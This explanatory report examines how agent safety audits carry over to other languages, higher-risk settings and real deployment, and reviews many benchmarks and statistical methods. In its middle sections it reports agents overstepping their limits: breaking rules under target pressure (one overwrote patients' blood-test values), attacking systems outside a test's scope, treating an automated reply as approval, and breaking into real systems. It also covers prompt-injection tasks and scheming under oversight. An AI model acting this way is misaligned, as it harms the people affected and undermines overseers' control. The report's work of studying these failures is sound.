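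harmful help = share of requests where the model opens the page × share of those where its answer is harmful.

For Claude Sonnet 4, this rate rose from 10.5% (49.2% × 21.4%) in English to 60.7% (79.3% × 76.5%) in Igbo. The four commercial models opened 39% of pages for harmful requests in English and 73% in Igbo. They opened about 95% of pages for harmless requests in both languages, so they weren't simply opening everything more often.

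Small models can look safer in a language they barely understand. Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful help on about 26% of requests in English and 11% in Swahili, even though it opened nearly every page in Swahili. Nawal and colleagues found that the four smallest models correctly summarised 99% of the harmful goals in English but only 10% to 48% in the four languages with the least text online. In those languages, the share of answers that failed to do the task rose from 8% to 22%, while genuine refusals stayed near 25%.

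The researchers used only automatic checks on the translations. When they kept only the Igbo requests that passed the strictest check, the average rise in page openings across all ten models fell from 27.5 to 23.3 points, so poor translation explains little of the rise.

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) covers more models but fewer languages. It tests 30 models on 108 unethical workplace requests, such as an order to show only male candidates for a job. Each model gets the requests in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi, with the same 21 tools each time. The study also varies the pressure on the agent, for example by adding that a manager had approved the request, and compares each model with itself on matching cases.

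When instructed to refuse unethical requests, 14 of the 30 models took harmful actions more often in Hindi than in English, 4 did so less often and 12 tied. In Portuguese, 14 did so more often than in English, 5 less often and 11 tied. There was no clear difference for Spanish or Mandarin. With neutral instructions, the models did worse than in English only in Hindi and Spanish, and the Hindi result was no longer statistically significant in an analysis limited to scenarios with complete data.

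Across the panel of models as a whole, the instructions mattered more than the language. Removing the ethical guidance raised the rate of harmful actions from 2.8% to 13.6%. But language could still have a large effect on individual models. Even with the ethical guidance, Llama-3.1-8B acted harmfully on 1.2% of requests in English and 40.2% in Hindi.

Bonás and colleagues also measured a "say-do gap", the mismatch between refusals and tool calls that Cartagena and Teixeira found in English. Among runs with a substantive tool call, 8.6% included both a harmful call and a refusal or objection in words. The share was 3.2% in Spanish and 16.1% in Mandarin. That difference is uncertain because a language model assigned the labels, and the only human check covered 83 cases in Portuguese. The tool calls themselves are better evidence, and 69% of those from say-do cases changed data when the researchers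 applied them to a simulated company.

### Fraud and data leaks in nine languages

National AI safety institutes and other government bodies from several countries tested the same tasks in English and eight translations. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report results for two unnamed agents on 156 fraud and data-leakage tasks per language. Some tasks ask for something harmful, some hide a prompt injection in what the agent reads, and some are ordinary jobs that a careless agent could do unsafely. Human annotators decided whether the agent passed:

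| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| Japanese | 52% | 25% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |
| Mandarin | 39% | 27% |
| Telugu | 33% | 14% |

(The Japanese and Mandarin rates are calculated from results for each type of task, and the Telugu rates are approximate. The Japanese team's model labels may differ from the main report's, but its English rates match those of A and B.)

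Model A did worse in every translation than in English. Model B did better in French than in English, so an auditor couldn't correct an English result by subtracting a standard penalty for translation. Each figure comes from a single run of each task, and a pass rate near 50% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points. Model A's English pass rate also ranges from 57% to 60% across the national teams' sections.

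The Korean team's matched comparison is stronger evidence because it uses the same tasks in both languages. Of 239 pairs of runs, 62 passed in both languages, 118 failed in both, 50 passed only in English, and 9 passed only in Korean. If language made no difference, the last two numbers should be about equal. The team noticed that the agents often went ahead with a task in Korean where they would have asked a question first in English, which is worrying when an agent can send money.

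However, the pass rate doesn't separate safety from competence. An agent fails an ordinary task if it refuses or can't work the tools. On a harmful task, an agent that can't work the tools may do less damage. The Canadian team found that both agents often completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, because their tool calls failed. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

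### How a judge can create or hide a language gap

The institutes also had two language models judge the runs. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of runs, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both judges were usually more lenient than the annotators but stricter in Mandarin, so a comparison that relied on them would make results in Mandarin look worse than they were.

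The Japanese team's results show what such errors do to a comparison between languages. These are pass rates according to people and to one of the judges:

| Tasks | Model | People, English | People, Japanese | Judge, English | Judge, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests for private data | A | 31% | 24% | 45% | 46% |
| Prompt injections | A | 66% | 58% | 26% | 29% |
| All harmful requests | B | 33% | 27% | 53% | 33% |
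| Ordinary requests | B | 28% | 35% | 72% | 48% |

People rated Model A safer in English in both rows, but the gap disappeared in the judge's scores. For Model B, the gap between languages on harmful requests was six points in people's ratings and about 20 in the judge's. On ordinary requests, people scored Model B seven points better in Japanese, while the judge scored it 24 points better in English. The last row covers only 25 tasks per language, so the seven-point gap could easily be chance, but the judge's 44-point error in English is much too large to be chance.

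A little algebra shows why an overall disagreement rate isn't enough to correct for this. Let p be the true share of safe runs, s the share of safe runs that the judge passes, and f the share of unsafe runs that it wrongly passes. The judge will report a pass rate of

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose the refund agent is safe in 60% of English runs and 40% of Korean runs. The judge passes 90% of safe runs in both languages, but it passes 10% of unsafe runs in English and 30% in Korean. The overall pass rate is then 0.54 + 0.04 = 58% in English and 0.36 + 0.18 = 54% in Korean, so a 20-point gap in safety appears as a 4-point gap. If the agent were equally safe in both languages, at 50%, the same judge would pass 50% of English runs and 60% of Korean runs, and the agent would look safer in Korean.

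An auditor can estimate s and f by having Korean speakers label a sample of the Korean runs, and then solve for the true rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the example, (0.54 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) recovers the 40%. The sample must be large enough to estimate both error rates. It must also come from the language in question, because the English values would give the wrong answer.

Judges do better when they have a correct answer to compare with. In OmnilingualGAIA2, the judge checks an agent's text against an expected one. On the runs where its verdict mattered, its agreement with people, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.89 in Turkish to 0.97 in English and Mandarin, where 1 would be perfect. An auditor can answer some safety questions without a judge. For example, the log records whether the refund agent called the payment tool, and for how much, in any language.

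### Tasks that change in translation

Translation can make a task harder or impossible to solve. One task in OmnilingualGAIA2 asks for events "whose titles begin with 'Research'". The Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese versions translated "titles" with a word for job titles. Claude solved the English task in all three runs but failed every run in those languages.

A correct translation can also lose information. In another task, a user with two American contacts tells the agent to delete "my contact" from the US. In English, the agent notices that the singular doesn't match and asks which contact to delete. In Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian, which have no articles and needn't mark the plural, Claude deleted both. Korean also lacks articles and needn't mark the plural, so a Korean customer who places two orders and asks the retailer to refund "my order" could get both refunded. A test that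 used only customers with one order would not detect this error.

Caciolai and colleagues tried to separate these causes for Claude. They attribute 55% of its gap to the agent, 35% to translation defects and 10% to scoring errors. Language models did most of the labelling, but people who checked 140 cases agreed with 91% of the labels. Translation defects caused 59% of the failures on tasks that Claude never solved in the other language. On tasks that it solved in some runs, Claude itself caused 75% of the failures. A task that the refund agent always solves in English and never in Korean is therefore worth checking for a bad translation.

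Translation breaks agent tasks especially easily because the same name may appear in the request, the database and the scoring code. In the institutes' Telugu tests, the translators wrote people's names in Telugu script, but the agents sometimes converted them back into English letters, so the tools found no match. To address this, Kuang and colleagues first trace which pieces of text must agree. Their software then leaves identifiers and codes unchanged, translates each shared name once and reuses that translation everywhere, and runs the same actions in the original and the translation to check whether the results match. Of 40 tasks translated into Chinese, 20% had broken references when each field was translated separately, compared with 2.5% under the full method, which includes human review.

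Some benchmarks also localise the tasks, changing their content to suit the country. GAIA-v2-LILT does this after translation. In the institutes' exercise, the Hindi version replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan payment service, with India's Airtel Money. Localised tasks are closer to those the agent will handle in use, but because their content has changed, a difference in scores may not come from the language. The retailer could use both kinds. Exact translations of its 200 English requests would show how much the change of language lowers the agent's scores, and requests written by Korean staff, with Korean banks, addresses and consumer rules, would give a better estimate of how the agent will perform.

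### From Python to other programming languages

A coding agent that passed an audit in Python may have to work in Java or Rust. This change avoids some of the problems above, because the request can stay in English and the auditor can score the result by running the program instead of asking a judge. But a new programming language usually brings a different compiler, libraries and error messages, so part of the agent's tool set also changes.

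In the cybersecurity strand of the institutes' exercise, two open-weight models attempted hacking puzzles with a Python tool and a command line, and removing either tool made no significant difference to their success. This is weak evidence about other programming languages, because a command line can often run Python too, and finding a hidden code in a puzzle is a different task from writing reliable software in Rust.

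A Python score therefore shouldn't be used as a score for another language. A bridging test could put the same faults in matching Python and Rust programs and check the agent's repairs with equivalent tests. It would show how much of the Python result carries over to Rust on the same task, but not whether the agent can handle faults that occur only in Rust.

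## What low-risk tests say about high-risk actions

Risk level is the hardest part of a deployment to reproduce in a test. An auditor can translate refund requests into Korean or connect a payment tool to a dummy account, but can't let an agent lose customers' money to see how often that happens. As a result, readers judge high-risk actions mostly from tests in which mistakes were harmless.

### Five parts of risk

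The risk of an action depends on at least five things: severity (how much harm a mistake does), reversibility (whether anyone can undo it), permissions (what the agent is allowed to do), whether an attacker is trying to make it go wrong, and supervision (whether a person checks the action before it takes effect). These can vary separately. For example, deleting a customer database is severe but reversible if there is a backup, while an email to the wrong customer can't be unsent, though it may do little harm.

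Two auditors could each run a "high-risk" test of the refund agent and mean quite different things by it:

| Part of risk | Payments audit | Fraud audit |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Refunds of up to $2,000 | Refunds of up to $50 |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall the money | Staff can cancel a request |
| Permissions | The agent pays the card itself | The agent only files requests |
| Attacker | None | Fraudsters with doctored receipts |
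| Supervision | None | Staff approve every refund |

The agent might pass both audits. But in Korea it pays customers itself and also deals with fraudsters, and neither audit tested that combination. Nobody could identify this gap from the label "high risk".

### What 40 benchmarks leave untested

Li and colleagues classified 40 benchmarks of agent safety published between 2023 and early 2026. Of these, 34 run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with imitation or simplified tools. Four use real software inside containers, one uses live systems, and one uses a language model to generate the tools' responses. Isolation keeps a test agent from deleting real records, but a sandbox is usually tidier than a company's own systems. These benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of what an agent does when a login fails halfway through a payment or the policy page is out of date.

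Of the benchmarks, 26 give the agent only a fixed, limited set of tools. An agent that can look up orders but not move money can't empty an account, so a clean result may be due to its tools rather than its restraint. Only 13 benchmarks give agents open-ended tools or let them plan on their own with a lasting memory.

Only two, ToolEmu and ODCV-Bench, weight harm by its severity. Elsewhere, as Li and colleagues point out, an unnecessary notification can count as much as a transfer of $10,000 to the wrong account. This can reverse a comparison between agents. The expected loss per case is

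expected loss = Σ pᵢ × cᵢ,

where pᵢ is the chance of mistake i and cᵢ is its cost. Suppose one refund agent sends a needless email in 5% of cases, at a cost of $1 each, and another pays the wrong person in 1% of cases, at a cost of $200 each. The agent that pays the wrong person fails a fifth as often, but it loses $2 per case instead of 5 cents.

None of the 40 is mainly about robustness, though seven touch on it. Robustness includes whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords or repeats a request. Passing a test on one wording may be enough for an action that staff can reverse, but when a payment is irreversible, a single lapse causes lasting harm.

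Some benchmarks are hard to classify. For example, Li and colleagues classify AgentDojo as having real tools in containers, although its bank and travel service are simulations. Moving a few benchmarks between categories wouldn't change the overall pattern.

### Real tools and emulated tools

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that use a real command line, file system and browser, along with local copies of workplace websites. The researchers wrote 80 tasks by hand and used GPT-4o to help expand them to 356. Language models play colleagues and customers, some of whom are manipulative. A script checks whether the agent did any damage, and GPT-4.1 reviews the whole run for unsafe attempts.

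As judged by GPT-4.1, the seven models in the study, all from 2024 and 2025, behaved unsafely on 49% to 73% of the tasks where they reached the risky point. When the user's request was harmless and no manipulative colleague was involved, the rates were 50% to 86%. In one such task, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key into shared code to complete the task.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest rate of harm on harmless requests, at 86%, but only 30% when the user was openly malicious. An auditor who tested only malicious requests, as AgentHarm does, would have badly underestimated how often this model causes harm by accident. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, did better on harmless requests but worse on malicious ones.

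Li and colleagues compare the 50% to 86% with results from ToolEmu, where even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, and conclude that more realistic environments produce higher unsafe rates. That may be true, but the comparison can't show it:

- The 23.9% belongs to ToolEmu's safest agent, while the OpenAgentSafety range covers seven models.
- The two benchmarks use different tasks, models and judges.
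- OpenAgentSafety's rates leave out tasks that the agent failed before it reached any danger.
- ToolEmu has GPT-4 invent the tools' responses, and human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures it identified as real-world risks.

To measure the effect of realism, someone would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with both real and emulated tools, and score them the same way.

OpenAgentSafety's judge, GPT-4.1, also makes large errors. In a sample of GPT-4o's runs, it found unsafe behaviour in 36%, while human reviewers found it in 72%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore treat their published rates as lower bounds.

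### Safe because it is too weak

The tasks that OpenAgentSafety leaves out are numerous. Depending on the model, agents failed on 35% to 49% of tasks before reaching the risky point, typically because they couldn't navigate a website, log in or use a tool correctly. Whether to count these runs as safe makes a large difference, because

unsafe share of all tasks = share that reach the risky point × share of those that turn out unsafe.

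The last column here is calculated from the published rates:

| Model | Reached the risky point | Unsafe once there | Unsafe share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 49% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51% | 63% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 53% | 34% |
| o3-mini | 57% | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek-R1 behaves unsafely more often than GPT-5 when it reaches a risky point. Its unsafe share over all tasks is slightly lower only because it gets stuck earlier. If it reached every risky point and behaved there as it does now, that share would rise from 32% to 63%. These figures are rough because GPT-4.1 overcounted early failures.

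If a model passes a safety test only because it lacks the ability to do harm, the result may not hold for the next model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did not take control of the network's research systems in any run, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run.

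A time limit can make test results falsely reassuring in the same way. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have missed at least half of its successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours, and the cost of a run fell from $429 to $168.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The results still show that GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were a poor guide to what its successors could do.

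The same applies to a refund agent that tries to pay a fraudster but can't work the payment form. The auditor should record this as a failed attempt rather than a refusal, and repeat the test whenever the retailer updates the model.

### Direct orders and incentives

An agent can also do harm without an attacker or a malicious user. ODCV-Bench tests this by putting agents under pressure to hit a target. In one scenario, an agent must recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have a blood-test value just above the limit, and the agent can edit their records. MiniMax-M2.7 treated these values as possible typing errors, without evidence, and overwrote all 25.

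Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, compared how 12 models behaved under an order to reach the target and under an incentive alone. Neither version of a scenario tells the agent to break a rule, and the files and tools are identical. The models completed 473 matched pairs of runs:

| | No violation under the incentive | Violation under the incentive |
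|---|---|---|
| No violation under the order | 284 | 30 |
| Violation under the order | 50 | 109 |

Agents broke the rules in 34% of these runs under an order and 29% under an incentive, so softening the instruction prevented few violations. Obeying the rules under an order was useful but incomplete evidence that an agent would also obey them under an incentive. In 30 of the 314 pairs where the agent obeyed the rules under the order, or about 10%, it broke them under the incentive.

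Some models responded quite differently to the two versions. GPT-OSS-120B broke the rules in 45% of ordered runs and 27.5% of incentive runs. GPT-5.5 broke them more often under the incentive, at 25% compared with 17.5%, but the two versions produced different outcomes in only five scenarios, so the difference could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs.

The setting of a task sometimes mattered far more than the form of the pressure. In two scenarios, the agent checks whether experimental data meet a statistical threshold and writes a report. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. Other details may have contributed to the difference, since there was only one scenario of each kind. Even so, an auditor who tested only the grant renewal would have seen very few violations.

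Newer models weren't reliably safer either. On the same scenarios, the violation rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Most of the changes in seven other model families were small enough to be due to chance.

These tests all took place in simulated workplaces, and language models scored the agents with no human check. Li and colleagues say the rates don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real use. The benchmark's severity scale also mixes harm with intent. Scores of 0 to 2 include negligence, while scores of 3 to 5 are for intentional violations, so an agent that carelessly wiped a database could score lower than one that knowingly adjusted a minor figure.

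### Fewer people watching

The retailer's Korean agent works without the staff who approved refunds in English. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examine what replaces such people when agents work alone. They didn't test any agents. They read 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, and recorded which safeguards a reader could clearly identify:

| Safeguard or feature | Documents that clearly describe it |
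|---|---|
| The tools the agent acts through | 40 |
| A record of its actions | 37 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the action | 2 |
| A way for affected people to challenge it | 1 |

One person did the coding, and the companies behind these systems may have safeguards that they don't disclose. The counts therefore show what an outsider can find out, not how common the safeguards are. Buyers can seldom learn whether anyone could stop an agent in time, although they can often learn what it can do.

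Shi and DiFranzo would place checks just before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. For the refund agent, that means a check before the payment but not before each order lookup. They don't recommend requiring approval for every step, because people who get constant requests start approving them out of habit. They also distinguish recovery from trying again. If the agent has refunded the wrong customer, running the task again may only send more money.

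Experiments on supervision itself are harder to interpret. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios, each under two sets of instructions. One set told the agent that it was trusted to operate independently. The other warned that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited and that the agent must watch for safety risks. On average, language-model judges found 47.1% of the runs unsafe, and the warning lowered the rate for most types of risk.

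The experiment varied what the agents were told about their authority but not whether anyone was watching them. GPT-5.4 also helped write the scenarios, played the user who pressed the agent to act, and was the main judge. The result is reasonable evidence that explicit limits help, but weak evidence about what happens when a human reviewer is removed.

More oversight may not always improve an agent's behavior. Li and colleagues note that increased oversight could raise the scheming rate by up to 25% in Hopman and colleagues' experiments. The retailer's auditor should therefore test the agent with and without the approval step and count the bad payments it attempts in each case.

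### Actions outside the permitted scope

A 2026 test by the UK institute (AISI) was riskier than planned. Agents were supposed to attack only simulated networks, but they also had live internet access so that they could download tools. AISI found 19 cases of agents acting outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 cases, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, in one of its 35 runs.

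OpenAI says the institute had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers, the software that normally blocks hacking activity, to measure what the model could do. The instructions listed systems that were out of bounds but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. The institute considers this omission a possible cause. The targets were simulated and safe to attack, but one extra permission let the agents affect real systems.

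Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a later set of tests, run entirely in simulation, in which agents attacked software outside the scope of a security test. A supply chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The classifiers were again turned off for these tests. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

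Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking before acting is a safeguard only if someone is there to refuse, though an auditor might give an agent credit for asking.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. OpenAI describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The security company Socket's post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures for going beyond the authorised target as 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. Both sets of results may be accurate, because the rates depend on the scenarios and on where each tester drew the boundary. Neither set justifies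 a general claim about whether Astra stays in scope.

The 29.2% also can't serve as an estimate for ordinary use. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so fewer attacks should succeed with them on. The model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which the institute calls the main limitation of its results. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, the institute thinks Astra might attempt such actions outside a simulation.

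### Measuring risk in real use

Agents have taken out-of-scope actions on real systems, not only in simulations. Help Net Security lists a breach of the software platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, unauthorised access to three organisations by Anthropic's models during tests, and an OpenAI agent's break-in to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. These incidents don't show how often agents take such actions, because the list leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Li and colleagues note that nobody has validated the results of agent-safety benchmarks against data on real incidents.

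A company can collect some of this data itself. The retailer can count in its logs how many of the agent's tool calls look something up and how many send money. Suppose each case takes nine lookups and one payment, and the agent makes a mistake in 1% of all calls. That 1% could mean that no payments go wrong, if all the mistakes are in lookups, or that one in ten does, if they are all in payments. The auditor therefore needs to report the error rate for payments separately.

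## How to reason from tested to untested conditions

Suppose the auditor scores payments separately, as the retailer needs, and finds no mistakes in 300 runs. The agent's true failure rate could still be above zero. An agent that gets one payment in a thousand wrong would complete 300 in a row without a mistake about three times in four.

### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails on each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

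(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 runs this gives 0.99%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have seen no complications in more than 30 patients approximate the bound by dividing 3 by the number of patients. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour, and finds that a bound of 1% requires 299 trials in which none occurs.

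If the 300 runs are spread over 30 conditions, with 10 in each, the formula with n = 10 gives a bound of 26% for any one condition. The 1% bound still applies to the average over the 30 conditions. If one condition failed 26% of the time and the other 29 never failed, the average would be 0.9%, and the auditor would still see no failures about one time in 20.

Lowering the bound to 1% in every condition would take 30 × 299 = 8,970 runs. The 26% bound is valid only for a condition that the reader picks in advance. To be 95% confident about all 30 conditions at once, the auditor would have to raise the bound to about 47%.

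A clean record is also weaker evidence when the failure is rare. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, after 520 clean trials. The clean record is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. A single failure in 520 trials would provide 1.7 times as much evidence. If the rates were instead 1% and 0.5%, the clean record would provide more evidence than a single failure.

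For rare failures, Kaur recommends tests that better distinguish safe agents from unsafe ones, rather than tests with more prompts. For example, if an attack works on 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt is as much evidence that an agent is safe as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without harm would be against a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. These percentages are invented. To estimate real ones, an auditor would need to have tried the attack on agents already known to be safe or unsafe.

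### Why repeated runs are not new tasks

All these bounds assume independent runs. Suppose the 300 runs covered 30 tasks, ten runs each, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails on a given task. The nine repeats of each task then add no information, and the bound on the share of tasks it fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%.

In the Singaporean and Korean institutes' test, Model B had no failures in 60 runs across six Singapore tasks. Counting runs gives an upper bound of about 5% on its failure rate, but counting tasks raises the bound to 39%. Model B's failure rate on Korea's tasks was 40%. The close match is partly luck, since a different team wrote those tasks.

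Most agents fall between the two extremes, succeeding on some tasks more often than on others. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate. With M tasks and N runs of each,

variance of the average = v/M + q/(N × M),

where v measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks and q measures how much the outcome varies between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48%. Its standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, which is 2.9 times too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites cases where the error is more than threefold.

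Repeats are still useful for checking whether an agent handles the same request consistently, but they don't show how it would handle requests the auditor never tried. Counting individual tool calls as trials would be even worse, because each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, as Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Chen accordingly presents the τ-bench results as conditional on the 30 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in the study.

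### Adding the use that nobody tested

To apply a test result to real use, the auditor needs the deployment mix, meaning the share of real use that falls in each condition. Say the tested conditions make up 70% of the mix, with a failure rate of at most 1%, and nobody has tested the other 30%. Without further assumptions, the agent could fail every time in the untested part, so the overall bound is

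0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 100% = 30.7%.

The bound uses a 100% failure rate for Korean requests because no data rule it out, though nobody expects the agent to fail every one. More runs in the tested conditions can't lower the bound much, since even a million without a failure would leave it at 30%.

Economists call this problem partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions narrow the answer to a range instead of a single value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes it from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. He defends reporting even a wide range because weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while a precise figure may rest on strong ones that few people would accept if they saw them. He calls using untenable assumptions to extend a result "wishful extrapolation". The drawback is that the range may be too wide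 to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Cochran tried worst-case bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing data and gave them up because they were often very conservative.

The retailer can see how much work the assumption does by trying several:

| Assumption about the untested 30% | Overall upper bound |
|---|---|
| None | 30.7% |
| It fails at most half the time | 15.7% |
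| Its failure rate is at most 10% | 3.7% |
| Its failure rate is at most 2% | 1.3% |
| Its failure rate is at most 1%, as in the tested part | 1.0% |

An auditor who reports 1% for all use is making the strong assumption in the last row and should say so. Even the weaker assumption that a new language at most doubles the failure rate would have been badly wrong for Llama-3.1-8B in Hindi.

A small test in the untested part does far more than a large one elsewhere. If the auditor samples 59 requests from the untested 30% and the agent handles them all correctly, the bound there falls to 5% and the overall bound to 0.7% + 1.5% = 2.2%. (Each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, so the sum has at least 90%.)

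### Reweighting results to match real use

Even when every condition has been tested, the overall failure rate depends on how often each one comes up. Suppose the agent fails on 1% of English requests and 4% of others. If 90% of the test requests are in English, the test shows

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%.

If only 40% of real requests are in English, the retailer should expect

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 4% = 2.8%.

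With the same agent, the retailer would see more than twice as many failures as the audit reported. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish deployment-weighted scores like this one for a few standard settings. If an audit gives the number of runs and failures in each condition, any reader can make the correction.

Reweighting gives each test result a weight equal to its condition's share of real use divided by that condition's share of the test. Here the weight is 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for English requests and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for the others. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains that reweighting is valid only if outcomes within each condition stay the same and the test data cover everything in the target. Reweighting therefore can't help with a condition that has no test data, because calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero.

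Large weights also magnify noise. In a test of 1,000 requests, the 4% would come from 4 failures in 100, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%. With the English rate held at 1%, the estimate for real use could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

The requirement of stable outcomes is often not met. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines how well software that predicts, early in a run, whether an agent will succeed works on models it wasn't built on. Adjusting the forecasts for each new model's actual success rate, which an auditor wouldn't know in advance, reduced the overall gap between forecast and observed failure rates from 10.6 to 4.2 points. Even with this information, forecasts for three models were still off by more than 10 points.

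The deployment mix is a forecast. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that writing down a distribution of inputs doesn't establish that future use will follow it, partly because what users do depends on how the system responds. Once fraudsters learn that the Korean agent pays out instantly, the retailer will probably get more doctored receipts than it would expect from its English records.

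Testers can avoid weights by sampling test cases from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), samples of real traffic predicted how often disallowed content occurred in production better than deliberately difficult prompts did in six of nine content categories. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, and less from changes in what users asked. For an agent with many tools, an accurate copy of those tools may therefore matter as much as the right mix of requests.

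### When a causal assumption permits transfer

Reweighting by language is simple because the auditor knows which requests are in which language. Deciding which other differences between customers to adjust for is harder. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, show that the answer depends on why two populations differ. They call a result transportable if it can be calculated for a new population from the old experiment, observations of the new population and explicit causal assumptions.

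Their example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the result for New York is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z).

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and do(x) means that the experimenters assigned the treatment. The first factor comes from the Los Angeles trial, and P*(z) is the share of each age group in New York.

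The same formula can give the wrong answer if z is only a proxy for something else. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which has no effect of its own but is related to age. If the cities have the same ages and New Yorkers merely acquire the skill younger, the trial result needs no adjustment. If New Yorkers are older, it needs adjusting. The data on language skill look the same in both cases, so no statistical test on them can determine which formula is right.

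The refund agent could have this problem with request length. Suppose it fails on 4% of short English requests and 16% of long ones, and half are long, which gives its overall failure rate of 10%. In Korea only 20% of requests are long, so reweighting gives 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 16% = 6.4%. That is right if Korean requests are shorter because customers have simpler problems. But if customers have the same problems and Korean just takes fewer characters to write, the estimate should stay at 10%. Both estimates assume the agent reads Korean as well as it reads English.

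Pearl and Bareinboim record such assumptions in a selection diagram, which has arrows from causes to effects and a marker on every mechanism that may differ between the two settings. An auditor who leaves a mechanism unmarked is claiming that it is the same in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for using the diagram. The procedure determines whether the transfer is possible and, if so, which formula to use, but it can't check whether the diagram is correct.

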